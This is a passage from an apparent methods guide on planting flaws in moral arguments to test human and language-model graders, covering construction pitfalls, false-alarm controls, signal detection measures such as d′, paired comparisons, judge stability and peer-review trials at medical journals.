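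Planting the opposite claim, that opt-out laws never increase donation, would be no safer. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time. They concluded that donation and transplantation rates are higher under opt-out, though the law is one factor among many. The cross-country study *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* describes the evidence as mixed. The words "sharply" and "every" make the planted sentence much stronger than even the more favourable studies support.

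The end of the sentence had to change as well. If the flawed version still recommended strict laws, a grader who knew the work of Chan and colleagues could swap the false claim for the true one, and the argument would still work. The flawed version instead recommends a law that lets families keep their veto, which the true evidence doesn't support because weak laws have done little for donation. Restoring the original sentence brings back both the accurate claim and the kind of law it supports.

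### Making the versions read alike

The clean version has 171 words, and the flawed ones have 173 or 174. The edits replace between a sixth and a quarter of the passage, while those in a test set called Tampered ML change about 2% of the text. Such a large share is hard to avoid in a short argument, and it makes the wording of the new sentences more important.

Confidence is harder to match than length. The clean version uses the phrase "the evidence so far suggests" because the evidence is limited. The false dilemma uses "probably" to bring its confidence closer to the clean version's. If it had ended "so an opt-out law must be right", a grader could have picked it out by its tone. The false premise is harder to match because the words "sharply" and "every" make it false. A tester who plants many such premises should put some equally sweeping but true claims into the clean versions. Otherwise,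 graders can do well by distrusting the word "every".

If a person wrote the argument and a language model wrote the flaw, the style may change mid-passage and reveal where the flaw is. Rewriting the passage with a single tool can make the style consistent. The clean version must go through the same tool, or the tool's style will identify the flawed version.

To find out whether any clues remain, the tester can hide the sentences that carry the flaw and ask readers to guess from the rest which version is flawed. With 100 pairs, guessing should give about 50 right answers, and luck would produce 60 or more only about 3% of the time. A score that high suggests that the rewriting left clues in the other sentences. The tester can check the edited sentences separately by asking readers to rate only how well they are written, without showing the argument around them.

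The experts' check works best in two stages. First, each expert reads both versions without knowing about the planted flaw and names the most serious fault in each. If several experts independently find the same factual or logical mistake in the clean version, that version isn't clean. Then the tester reveals the planted flaw and asks the experts whether it is real. The second stage is necessary because experts can miss a real flaw, and keeping only the flaws they found unaided would leave only the easy ones. For a moral argument, the panel should include people on both sides of the question, since opponents of opt-out may be too harsh on any argument for it and supporters too lenient.

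### Who should write the flaw?

Writing and labelling everything by hand is slow. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Xu, Ding and colleagues estimate that screening, labelling and rephrasing about 500 sentences took nearly 63 hours of one person's time. Those were single sentences from an internet joke forum, and whole moral arguments would take longer.

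A common compromise is to have a language model write the first draft and experts revise it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did this for a set of hard science questions. GPT-4 drafted explanations that argued for wrong answers, and 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs, tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. They also had to leave one clear "first error" that other experts would agree on. The experts changed 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 as they were, so the model seldom produced a satisfactory flaw by itself.

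The researchers gave a language model the correct and flawed solutions together, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its answer matched the experts' record for 74% of the science questions and 93% of a separate set of mathematical and technical problems. Some mismatches were probably the model's mistakes, but the researchers take the result as a sign that it can be unclear where an error lies, even when the right answer is known. Agreement may well be lower for moral arguments, where people often disagree about which premise is flawed.

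The study also shows why testers should record in advance what counts as finding the flaw. GPT-4o did about as well as the best models at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but much worse at naming the error. In another part of the study, programmers examined explanations that reached the right verdict on a piece of code for wrong or incomplete reasons. Their accounts of what was wrong matched only 26% of the time, compared with 60% for a broader set of explanations. A flawed moral argument can easily reach a true conclusion for bad reasons too. Without a written standard, two people checking a grader's comments could disagree about whether it had found the flaw.

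Models can also do nearly all the work of planting errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started from 623 peer-reviewed machine-learning papers. A model listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages to undermine it. At first the models tended to make superficial or stylistic mistakes, so the researchers required a conceptual error that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 together wrote 13,179 errors.

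The researchers discarded most of these errors. A fresh copy of the model that had written an error first judged whether the error was valid and whether it was too easy. The copy then looked for the error in the altered paper, and the researchers discarded any error it found. They ended with 713 pairs of a paper and an error. About 5% of GPT 5's errors and about 32% of Gemini's were still eligible at the end. When people checked 59 errors from each model, they judged 97% of GPT 5's and 90% of Gemini's to be real.

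Five models then tried to find the errors. GPT 5 did best, catching 39.1% when it could name ten suspect passages and 9.0% when it could name one. These figures are low partly because the filter had removed the errors that a model could find. Filtering is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how often graders would miss ordinary errors. A tester who filters moral arguments this way should report how many flaws the filter removed.

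The third method, a system called SMARTYPAT, builds fallacies from logical rules. Xu and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 11 kinds of fallacy in Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. The accident fallacy, for example, is applying a general rule too rigidly. Its Prolog rule requires an object that carries an instruction, a reasonable reading of the instruction and an unreasonable one. In their example, the instruction on a shampoo bottle is to lather, rinse and repeat. The reasonable reading is to wash once or twice, and the unreasonable one is to wash forever. A language model supplies new facts that fit the pattern, Prolog finds the combinations that satisfy the rule, and the model turns each combination into a sentence.

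The rules helped. GPT-4o scored the sentences from 0 to 3 for how well they showed the intended fallacy. SMARTYPAT averaged between 2.83 and 3.00 on every type, while simply asking a model for examples gave averages from 1.78 to 2.60. Xu and colleagues didn't write rules for equivocation or false dilemma, because models already produced these well when asked directly. So two of the three flaws in the organ-donation example don't seem to need formal rules. But the equivocations were one-line jokes that relied on words like "pound", which can mean money or weight. It is harder to use "consent" in two senses in a policy argument without making the shift obvious.

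Rules also don't guarantee that the label is right. Xu and colleagues admit that the facts a model supplies may not fit the rule, and a rule doesn't determine whether a charitable reader would excuse the flaw.

For moral arguments, having experts correct a model's draft looks like the best of these methods. It takes less work than writing by hand, and the experts can make judgments that filters and rules cannot, such as whether a premise is false or only unpopular.

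### What SMARTYPAT found about graders

Xu and colleagues tested nine models on the 502 joke-forum posts and on 502 sound sentences from ordinary web pages. The models caught almost all of the fallacies, but they also labeled many of the sound sentences fallacious. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board as too general.

The models' F1 scores, which reflect both misses and false alarms, ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93 on the original posts. If the models had missed nothing, the lowest and highest scores would correspond to false-alarm rates of roughly 37% and 14%.

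Models that reason step by step before answering tended to over-flag more. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored lower than its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek V3, and Claude 3.7 scored slightly lower with extended thinking than without it. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overanalyse, perhaps because they treat a question about fallacies as implying that there is one. But the two lowest scores belonged to Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which are not reasoning models. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

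The fallacies came from a forum for silly science questions, such as why meteors always land in craters, while the sound sentences came from general web text of similar length. A model could have caught many of the fallacies by recognising a joke, so the near-perfect detection is weak evidence that the models followed the reasoning. The false alarms are more informative for anyone building moral arguments, because they show that a grader may object to harmless generalisations, which are very common in moral arguments.

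### How construction goes wrong

**The edit creates no real error.** In most of the invalid errors in FLAWS, the model had restated one of the paper's assumptions or drawn attention to a limitation that was already there. In a related problem, four of Recchia and colleagues' 95 corrupted solutions to technical problems still reached the right answer. In the organ-donation passage, changing "every adult would get a letter" to "most adults would get a letter" would make the argument a little weaker, but a grader could reasonably think that it still works. The tester can again use the test from the second step of the procedure and check whether the edited passage still gives a good reason for its conclusion.

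**The edit creates a second error.** Suppose the tester had planted the false claim about every country but kept the words "so the states should make theirs strict". The conclusion that families should lose the power to refuse would then not follow, because the planted claim is that laws work even where families have that power. A grader who pointed this out would have found a real mistake, but the tester would record a miss. Changes can spread further in longer texts, so Xi and colleagues had a model search each altered paper for every passage that the error affected. For a short argument, the tester can list the premises of the flawed version afresh and compare them with the original list to check that only one step is broken.

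**The clean version was already flawed.** Recchia and colleagues reviewed 187 technical problems by hand and kept only 95. They dropped some because the original solution contained a mistake or gave too little detail to check. Fluent prose written by a model is an especially risky starting point. In the same project, models wrote legal arguments, half of them for the wrong answer, and three lawyers checked every sentence. At least two of the lawyers found fault with 196 of the 522 sentences, and exactly one did with another 103. The second figure matters more here because it measures how often one expert faults a sentence that the other two accept.

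The organ-donation argument would have had this problem without its sentence about living donors. A well-informed grader could have objected that opt-out laws may lose as many donors as they gain, and correctly marked down the supposedly clean version, but the score would then look like a false alarm. Peer review gives some protection, which is partly why Xi and colleagues chose published conference papers. There is no comparable collection of moral arguments that experts have certified as sound.

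**Polishing the text can remove the planted flaw.** A language model asked to make a passage clearer may properly change "would have consented to donation" to "would not have objected to donation", which removes the equivocation. It may also soften "every country" to "many countries", or "only two choices" to "two main choices", and so make a flawed claim fair. Models don't always copy text exactly even when they are supposed to. In FLAWS, the inserting model had to quote the passage it was replacing, and the researchers dropped an error if the quotation didn't closely match the paper. This check removed 12% of Gemini's remaining errors and 21% of GPT 5's. The tester can tell the rewriting tool to leave certain words alone, but should still compare the final text with the plan, because if a flaw has disappeared, every grader who reads the passage correctly will be marked as having missed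 it.

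## How is detection measured, and why are clean arguments needed?

The tester gives graders the flawed and clean versions of the arguments and counts the planted flaws they catch. The count depends on what the tester accepts as a catch, and it means little until the tester knows how often the same graders object to arguments with no planted flaws.

### Four things that people call detection

Take the version of Dana's argument in which "responsible" first means "a cause of" and then "careless". In the clean version, Dana was reading a text message when she hit the boy, so she really was careless. A grader might react to the flawed version in any of these ways:

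1. **A lower grade.** The grader gives it 60 out of 100, and gives the clean version 75.
2. **A flag.** The grader writes, "There is a serious problem with the reasoning."
3. **A location.** The grader writes, "The step from 'responsible' to 'careless' doesn't work."
4. **An explanation.** The grader writes, "Her choice of road was one cause of the accident, but that doesn't make her a careless driver."

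A grader can give the flawed essay a lower grade without identifying the planted flaw. For example, it might give the essay a 60 and comment only that it should have asked whether the family can afford the treatment, a criticism that applies equally to the clean version.

A judge can also object to a flawed answer without identifying the flaw. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked model judges to check answers that cited internet standards, including some that newer standards had replaced. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citations, not the documents. It objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11. Counting every objection as a detection would have raised its detection rate from 46% to 100%.

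Graders can also explain an error correctly and still give a high grade. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models mark real high-school mathematics exams. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "major error" but awarded 11 marks out of 14, mostly because the later steps followed sensibly from the mistake. The human expert awarded 2 because the later proof was about the wrong function. In another case, the model identified both of a student's faults but gave 10 marks where the expert gave 5. The researchers chose these cases because the scores were far apart, so they don't show how often this happens.

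In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model auditor correctly called a planted problem critical in 22 of 23 research records, but did not lower the relevant score as far as its rubric required. The paper suggests that models should list the faults they find and that a fixed rule should turn the list into a grade. For moral arguments, somebody would have to decide how many marks to deduct for a broken step that the conclusion depends on. Reasonable markers will differ on that, particularly when the rest of an essay is good, so it is safer to record the grade and the explanation separately.

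*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) scores reviewers of malicious code in a similar way. A reviewer gets one point for blocking the code, one for describing the vulnerability correctly and one for supporting the description with the right facts and places in the code. Only a reviewer with all three points counts as having blocked the code because of the vulnerability. The same scoring would suit moral arguments if the first point were given for marking the argument down.

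### What a detection rate leaves out

A grader who writes "this argument equivocates" under every essay will catch every planted equivocation and explain some of them correctly. Only tests on clean arguments can reveal that this grader also reports equivocation where there is none.

Shah and colleagues found a model that behaved much like this. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, about the same number as far stronger models. But the researchers also wrote 48 control answers that cited the same old standards for a date before the replacements existed, so the citations were correct. Qwen flagged 43 of those too. It was flagging old documents without comparing the dates. After the researchers added two worked examples to its instructions, including one of a correct answer that should pass, its false alarms fell to 5 of 48.

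The tester also has to decide what counts as a false alarm. Shah and colleagues gave the judges correct answers that cited the newer standard. Gemini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B each objected to about two in five of them, but never claimed that the standard was out of date. Most objections were about the content, perhaps because the question used the old document's title. The false-alarm rate would be around 40% if the tester counted every objection, but zero if the tester counted only claims that the standard was out of date, which was the flaw being tested.

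This problem will be worse with moral arguments, because a clean version may contain a moral premise that many people reject, and a grader who rejects it has not raised a false alarm. The fairest rule is to apply one standard to both versions, rather than requiring the exact explanation on flawed arguments and counting any complaint on clean ones. If a hit means saying that "responsible" changes its meaning, then a false alarm means saying the same about the clean version, where the meaning stays constant. The tester can separately count claims of other definite mistakes, such as a false statistic, and have experts check them.

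### Separating skill from suspicion

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed arguments in which the grader catches the planted flaw. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean arguments that the grader wrongly calls flawed. Two graders, Asha and Ben, each read a large number of both kinds:

- Asha catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the clean arguments.
- Ben catches 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags 60% of the clean arguments.

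Ben has the higher detection rate. To see whether he is the better grader, we need to distinguish between a grader's ability to tell flawed arguments from clean ones and their readiness to call an argument flawed.

Signal detection theory does this with a simple model. Each argument gives the grader some impression of how faulty it is. The impressions vary, but on average flawed arguments seem worse than clean ones. The grader flags an argument when the impression passes a certain threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

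d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that flawed and clean arguments make. A grader who can't tell them apart has H equal to F and therefore a d′ of zero, however many flaws that grader catches. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the grader is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the grader flags readily.

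For Asha, d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. For Ben, it is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Ben is about half as sensitive as Asha, and catches more flaws only by flagging many more arguments, including clean ones.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 10% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Expected hit rate if F were 10% | 80% | 40% |
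| Expected hit rate if F were 60% | 99% | 90% |

The last two rows hold d′ fixed and move the threshold. Ben would catch only 40% of the flaws if he were as cautious as Asha, and Asha would catch nearly all of them if she were as suspicious as Ben. With equal numbers of flawed and clean arguments, Ben is the better choice as things stand only if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Even then, asking Asha to flag more freely would be better.

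Asking may not work, though. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used four rules to re-score the findings of several models that audit computer code, and found that how the auditors compared depended on the rule. The obvious solution, comparing them at the same false-alarm rate, was not possible between 3.3% and 34.0% for one family of models, which had no setting in that range under those rules. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random, would move only the threshold. In 168,000 factual trials with three models, it also changed sensitivity.

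The two quantities are still worth separating, because a change in accuracy can come from either. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked them. When these accounts became more elaborate, the models still caught about 99% or more of the errors and named the broken requirement in 98% of those cases. But in the condition where the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models were no worse at detecting errors but had become more likely to report them in correct recommendations, and the average c fell from −0.94 to −1.58.

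The near-perfect hit rate probably won't carry over to moral arguments, because the evidence of each error was always on the screen, and few moral essays are as easy to check as a restaurant's price. The growing suspicion might carry over, since writers often assure readers that they have weighed every objection, and a grader could reasonably want that confirmed.

Hit rates this high also make d′ hard to measure. If a grader catches every flaw, z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch to the number of catches and one to the number of arguments. A grader who catches 30 out of 30 then gets z(H) = 2.14, and one who catches 300 out of 300 gets 2.94, so a perfect grader's d′ depends partly on the size of the test. This makes Chen and colleagues' finding that d′ hardly changed weaker evidence than their finding about false alarms. To compare good graders, a tester needs flaws that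 those graders sometimes miss.

### Small tests and rare flaws

Because good pairs are slow to make, tests will tend to be small. If Asha's 80% came from catching 24 of 30 flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%, which includes both a mediocre hit rate and Ben's. If she also flagged 3 of 30 clean arguments, the interval for her false-alarm rate runs from about 3% to 26%.

The uncertainty in d′ comes from the uncertainty in both rates. With 30 flawed and 30 clean arguments, Asha's d′ would lie between about 1.3 and 2.9, and Ben's between about 0.3 and 1.8. These ranges overlap, even though the best estimate of Asha's d′ is twice Ben's. Four times as many arguments would halve the width of the ranges, and they would no longer overlap.

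Running a model again on the same arguments doesn't solve this. Ten runs on 30 arguments produce 300 answers, but an unusually easy argument is easy all ten times. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments from only 19 tasks, and they based their intervals on the tasks. A tester who makes three flawed versions of each argument should also treat those versions as a group.

A test with equal numbers of flawed and clean arguments can also overstate how useful a grader's flags will be outside it. Suppose that only 5% of the essays in a real collection contain the kind of flaw under test. In 1,000 essays, Asha catches 40 of the 50 flawed ones but also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. About 30% of Asha's 135 flags are therefore right, compared with 89% in the balanced test. For Ben, the share falls from 60% to 7%.

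These figures assume that H and F stay the same when flaws become rare. That may not hold for people, who may look less carefully when there is seldom anything to find. Nobody knows how common equivocation or circularity is in ordinary moral essays, so a tester reporting how far to trust a grader's flags should give the answer for several plausible shares of flawed essays.

### One argument at a time, or two side by side?

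The tester can show graders one argument at a time, or show them the clean and flawed versions side by side and ask which is better argued. The paired method keeps a grader's threshold for flagging flaws from affecting the score, because Ben can't flag both versions and has to choose. On the same bell-curve model, Asha would pick the clean version about 93% of the time and Ben about 77%, so the more sensitive grader gets the better score.

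Guessing gives 50% on a paired test, so 60% is poor. Graders may also prefer whichever argument comes first. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore shows every pair in both orders, so that a model that always answers "A" scores 50%. An earlier version of the benchmark always put the right answer first, and most models got a perfect score that reflected only the layout.

A stricter rule, which *J1* (2025) calls position-consistent accuracy, gives credit only when the grader is right in both orders. Under this rule, a grader who guesses at random each time passes 25% of the pairs, and one who always picks the first argument passes none. A score of 50% is therefore at chance under the ordinary rule but well above chance under the strict one, so a report has to state which rule it used.

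Paired tests have other disadvantages. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), earlier research found that length and tone influence paired comparisons more than single ratings. This matters less if the tester has matched the two versions closely in both. A bigger worry is that a pair makes the flaw too easy to find, because it gives the grader a corrected copy that someone marking a real essay wouldn't have. The two versions of the organ-donation argument, for example, share most of their wording, so a grader who sees both can go straight to the sentences that differ.

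A grader may also pick the right argument from each pair but give both the same mark when it rates them separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes this as a gap between paired verdicts that look decisive and single scores that barely differ. Single ratings are the better test if the grader will be used to mark essays one at a time. Pairs are more useful for checking whether it can see the difference at all. A person giving single ratings should see only one version of each essay, because anyone who has read the clean version will notice what has changed. A model can rate both in separate sessions.

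### Clean arguments that resemble fallacies

A false-alarm rate depends on which clean arguments the tester uses. A grader who objects to every appeal to experts will raise no false alarms if none of the clean arguments cites an expert. Singh and colleagues found that the standard tests of fallacy detection have this weakness.

These tests contain texts labelled with a type of fallacy and others labelled "none". Two annotators checked 183 "none" texts from four collections for scheme-matched controls (good arguments that share a fallacy's scheme) and found three. The rest were arguments of other kinds or not arguments at all, and in one collection 65% were fragments, questions or off-topic remarks. A system could do well on such texts by recognising the pattern of an appeal to authority without checking whether the authority was a good one.

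To test whether systems wrongly flag good arguments that resemble fallacious ones, the researchers used a language model to write new controls. For each fallacious comment in CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments on news articles, the model wrote a good argument with the same conclusion and argument scheme. If the original cited a talk-show host on the climate, the control might cite a climatologist. A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6% of the collection's own texts labeled "none" but 58.9% of the new controls. For a classifier trained on Reddit comments, the rate rose from 5.7% to 62.0%.

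Those increases could have come from the way the controls were written, since a classifier might be more likely to flag prose from a language model as fallacious. So for each fallacy the model also wrote a wrong-scheme control, an argument on the same topic and of similar length and tone that used a different scheme. In the climate example, it might argue from a large survey of temperature records. If style were the problem, the classifier should label both kinds of control an appeal to authority about equally often. Instead, it gave the scheme-matched controls the original fallacy's label about 41 percentage points more often. It gave the wrong-scheme controls that label only 0.4% of the time, and 85.9% of the time it gave them the label of the fallacy that matches their own scheme. It would probably have labelled the survey argument a hasty generalization. The classifier had learned to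 recognise schemes, and it labelled each one a fallacy whether or not the argument used it well.

Three annotators checked whether the scheme-matched controls were good arguments and approved 67 of 72. The classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 approved controls from CoCoLoFa. To test the annotators, the researchers had mixed eight known fallacies into the batch, and the annotators caught seven, seven and six of them. The researchers also found 13 scheme-matched arguments that people had written long before the study. The classifier flagged seven of these, compared with 21 of 110 genuine arguments that used none of the eight schemes.

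The results for general-purpose language models are more mixed. The researchers gave the same texts to three models without any training on the task:

| Detector | Flagged among "none" texts | Flagged among scheme-matched controls | Difference when asked only yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
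| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

The middle columns show the results when the models had to name a type of fallacy or answer "none". Like the classifier, all three tended to name the fallacy that went with the argument's scheme. But when the researchers asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy, the models flagged the scheme-matched controls less often than the ordinary "none" texts. Singh and colleagues suggest that having to name a type pushes a model towards whichever scheme it recognises. That seems plausible, and it means the large gap for the trained classifier is a poor guide to how a general-purpose model will behave under different instructions. A tester should measure false alarms with the same instructions the grader will use in practice.

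The results have other limits. The size of the increase depends on the model that wrote the controls, and the researchers warn against expecting a rate of 58.9% in ordinary use. Annotators approved only 77.5% of the wrong-scheme controls they checked. The three general-purpose models had to answer with a label and no reasoning, which is unlike writing comments on an essay. All the texts were short online comments, and none of the collections was designed to test moral argument.

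The basic lesson probably carries over, because moral arguments rely on a few familiar schemes. A test with planted weak analogies also needs some strong ones, or a grader who dislikes all analogies will seem good at spotting weak ones. A suitable control for equivocation repeats an ambiguous word such as "consent" but keeps to one meaning. A grader who has only learned that "consent" is often ambiguous will flag both the control and the argument that equivocates.

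A clean version made by repairing one step of a flawed argument usually meets this need, since it keeps the scheme. Singh and colleagues avoided such edits because wording left over from the fallacy might cause a flag. In a planted-flaw test, the shared wording is useful because it leaves fewer differences besides the flaw that could explain a gap in grades. It makes sense to use both kinds of control, since the repaired version tests whether the grader responds to the error and a newly written clean argument tests whether it penalizes the scheme itself.

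### Choosing look-alikes instead of writing them

In Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* competition (2026), teams built systems to separate real Reddit comments that were fallacious from ones that were sound. The organisers chose each sound comment because its reasoning resembled a particular fallacy. Singh and colleagues' CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 26.2% of these sound comments as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of ordinary "none" comments from Reddit and 42.9% of their own scheme-matched Reddit controls. Choosing sound comments that resembled fallacies therefore made the test harder, but not as hard as writing arguments that answer the critical question. The Touché set and the scheme-matched set covered different comments, which may explain part of the difference.

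The official results from Touché (2026) are detailed enough to calculate H and F for each system. The winner on the unembellished text caught 78.3% of the fallacies and flagged 16.9% of the sound comments, for a d′ of 1.74. The runner-up had the lowest detection rate, 63.5%, but flagged only 12.7% of the sound comments. The system in tenth place out of twelve had the highest detection rate, 92.2%, but also flagged 55.1% of the sound comments.

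The eight entries from third to tenth place had almost the same sensitivity, with d′ between 1.21 and 1.31, but their detection rates ranged from 65% to 92%, almost entirely because some flagged comments more readily than others. The organisers' own language-model baseline came last and could not tell fallacious comments from sound ones. It caught 77.4% of the fallacies, nearly as high a rate as the winner's, but also flagged 77.1% of the sound comments.

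Teams could also use an "enhanced" text, which the organisers, knowing the right answers, had rewritten to make the reasoning more explicit. In their example, a comment complaining about two unreliable Hondas became a claim that "every Honda on the road is a ticking time bomb". The best score (the average F1 for the two classes) rose from 0.807 on the plain text to 0.957 on the enhanced text. A simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.875 on the enhanced text, higher than any system's score on the plain text. The rewriting had evidently made the vocabulary reveal much of the answer, just as the word "every" can give away a planted false premise.

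### Steady grades and harmless edits

A lower grade is evidence of detection only if the grader's marks are otherwise steady. If a model gives the same essay 70 one day and 75 the next, a drop of five marks after planting a flaw may mean nothing. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, present a tool that checks for this with three measures:

- The **repeat flip rate** is how often the verdict changes when the model judges exactly the same item again.
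- The **invariant flip rate** is how often it changes after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instructions or putting the rubric's criteria in a different order.
- The **degradation detection rate** is how often the verdict gets worse after an edit that does matter, such as inserting a factual inconsistency.

The researchers tried three judges on three tasks. The judges scored conversations from 1 to 10, chose the better of two answers to a search question, and marked solutions to mathematics problems right or wrong. Two different models wrote the edits, which is why most of the results are ranges:

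| Task and judge | Repeat flips | Flips after harmless edits | Degradation detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 62.9–65.4% |
| Conversations: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65.4–68.9% |
| Conversations: Gemma 3 4B | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47.4–53.0% |
| Search answers: GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2–5.3% | 10.5% | Not measured |
| Search answers: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.6–2.6% | 8.1–8.6% | Not measured |
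| Search answers: Gemma 3 4B | 0.3–0.4% | 13.8–16.0% | Not measured |
| Mathematics: GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41.1–54.9% |
| Mathematics: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6–67.6% |
| Mathematics: Gemma 3 4B | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9.2–10.0% |

A judge can be steady and still miss flaws. Gemma, the smallest of the three, was the steadiest on conversations but the least likely to lower its score when the conversation got worse. On search answers, it almost never changed its choice when asked again, but a harmless edit changed up to 16% of its choices. On mathematics, it agreed with the answer key about 90% of the time before any edits but detected only one degradation in ten.

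Harmless edits can change a score greatly in single cases. In one demonstration, reordering the rubric cut DeepSeek's average score for a conversation from 9.5 to 2.0. A tester who had also planted a flaw would have taken the drop as evidence that the model detected it.

The tool doesn't measure degradation for paired choices, because an answer that has been made worse may still be the better of the two. A planted-flaw pair largely avoids this problem, since its versions are the same apart from the error. But the degradation measure requires only a worse verdict, so a judge that lowers its score without being able to say why does as well as one that explains the error. A test of moral graders would therefore also have to assess their comments.

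Changing the model that wrote the edits moved the invariant flip rate by only 0.5 points on average, but it moved the degradation detection rate by 7.5 points, and by 19 points for DeepSeek on mathematics. It is evidently easier for two writers to agree on what a harmless edit looks like than to plant equally noticeable errors, so two testers who plant flaws in the same moral arguments could report quite different detection rates for the same grader.

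## How often do human graders catch planted flaws?

In trials at medical journals, reviewers typically caught between a quarter and a third of the serious errors planted in a paper. These trials are the best evidence on how people do in planted-flaw tests, although checking a report of a drug trial is very different from checking a moral argument. People have done better with short texts when they knew to look for fallacies, but their judgments still changed with what they were told about the author.

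### Eight errors in one paper

In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted but not yet published. They added eight errors in method, analysis and interpretation and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, they commented on two of the eight errors. In the *BMJ* editorial *Peer review*, Smith (1997) reports that nobody spotted more than five and that 16% spotted none.

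Neither hiding the author's name from reviewers nor requiring them to sign their reports significantly changed how many errors they found. The average was between 1.7 and 2.1 under every arrangement.

Four of the five groups knew they were in a study. The fifth received the paper as if it were an ordinary submission and did not do significantly better or worse. In *Peer review*, a chapter written as a conversation with Socrates, Martyn (2011) says the journal told reviewers afterwards what it had done, and a few felt tricked and wrote angry letters. So the first four groups apparently knew about the study but not about the errors. A separate trial of real submissions by van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans also found no sign that being in a study changed the quality of reviews.

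Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test in 1998 for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, using an invented paper. Most of the 203 reviewers missed two-thirds of the major errors, according to Spencer's *The problem with peer review in scientific publishing* (2013). That is a short opinion piece by a medical student, so it is weaker evidence than the *BMJ* trials, but it agrees with them.

### Nine major errors in each of three papers

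Schroter, Black and colleagues reported a larger trial at the *BMJ* in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They chose three published papers that reviewers from any specialty could judge, each reporting a randomised trial of ways to organise clinical work, such as keeping medical records. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Of the 1,256 reviewers they considered, 609 agreed to take part.

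The results for major errors come from *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial. The figures for minor errors come from *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on academic publishing.

| Test | Errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, one paper | 8 | 2 | 25% |
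| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |
| Schroter and colleagues, all three papers | 5 minor in each | 0.85 to 1.09 | 17% to 22% |

Reviewers differed a great deal in how many major errors they found. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9, so a reviewer one standard deviation below average found fewer than one, while a reviewer the same distance above average found four or five.

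Reviewers found some errors much more often than others. They were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. In all three papers, they most often caught biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that could favour one treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers may have caught this error most often because randomisation is among the first things anyone learns to check in a trial. If so, graders of moral arguments may do best on fallacies they learned by name.

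These reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. Some searched for the papers and found the published originals. Of these, some assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted them and looked harder. Graders could likewise find the original of a moral argument adapted from a well-known essay.

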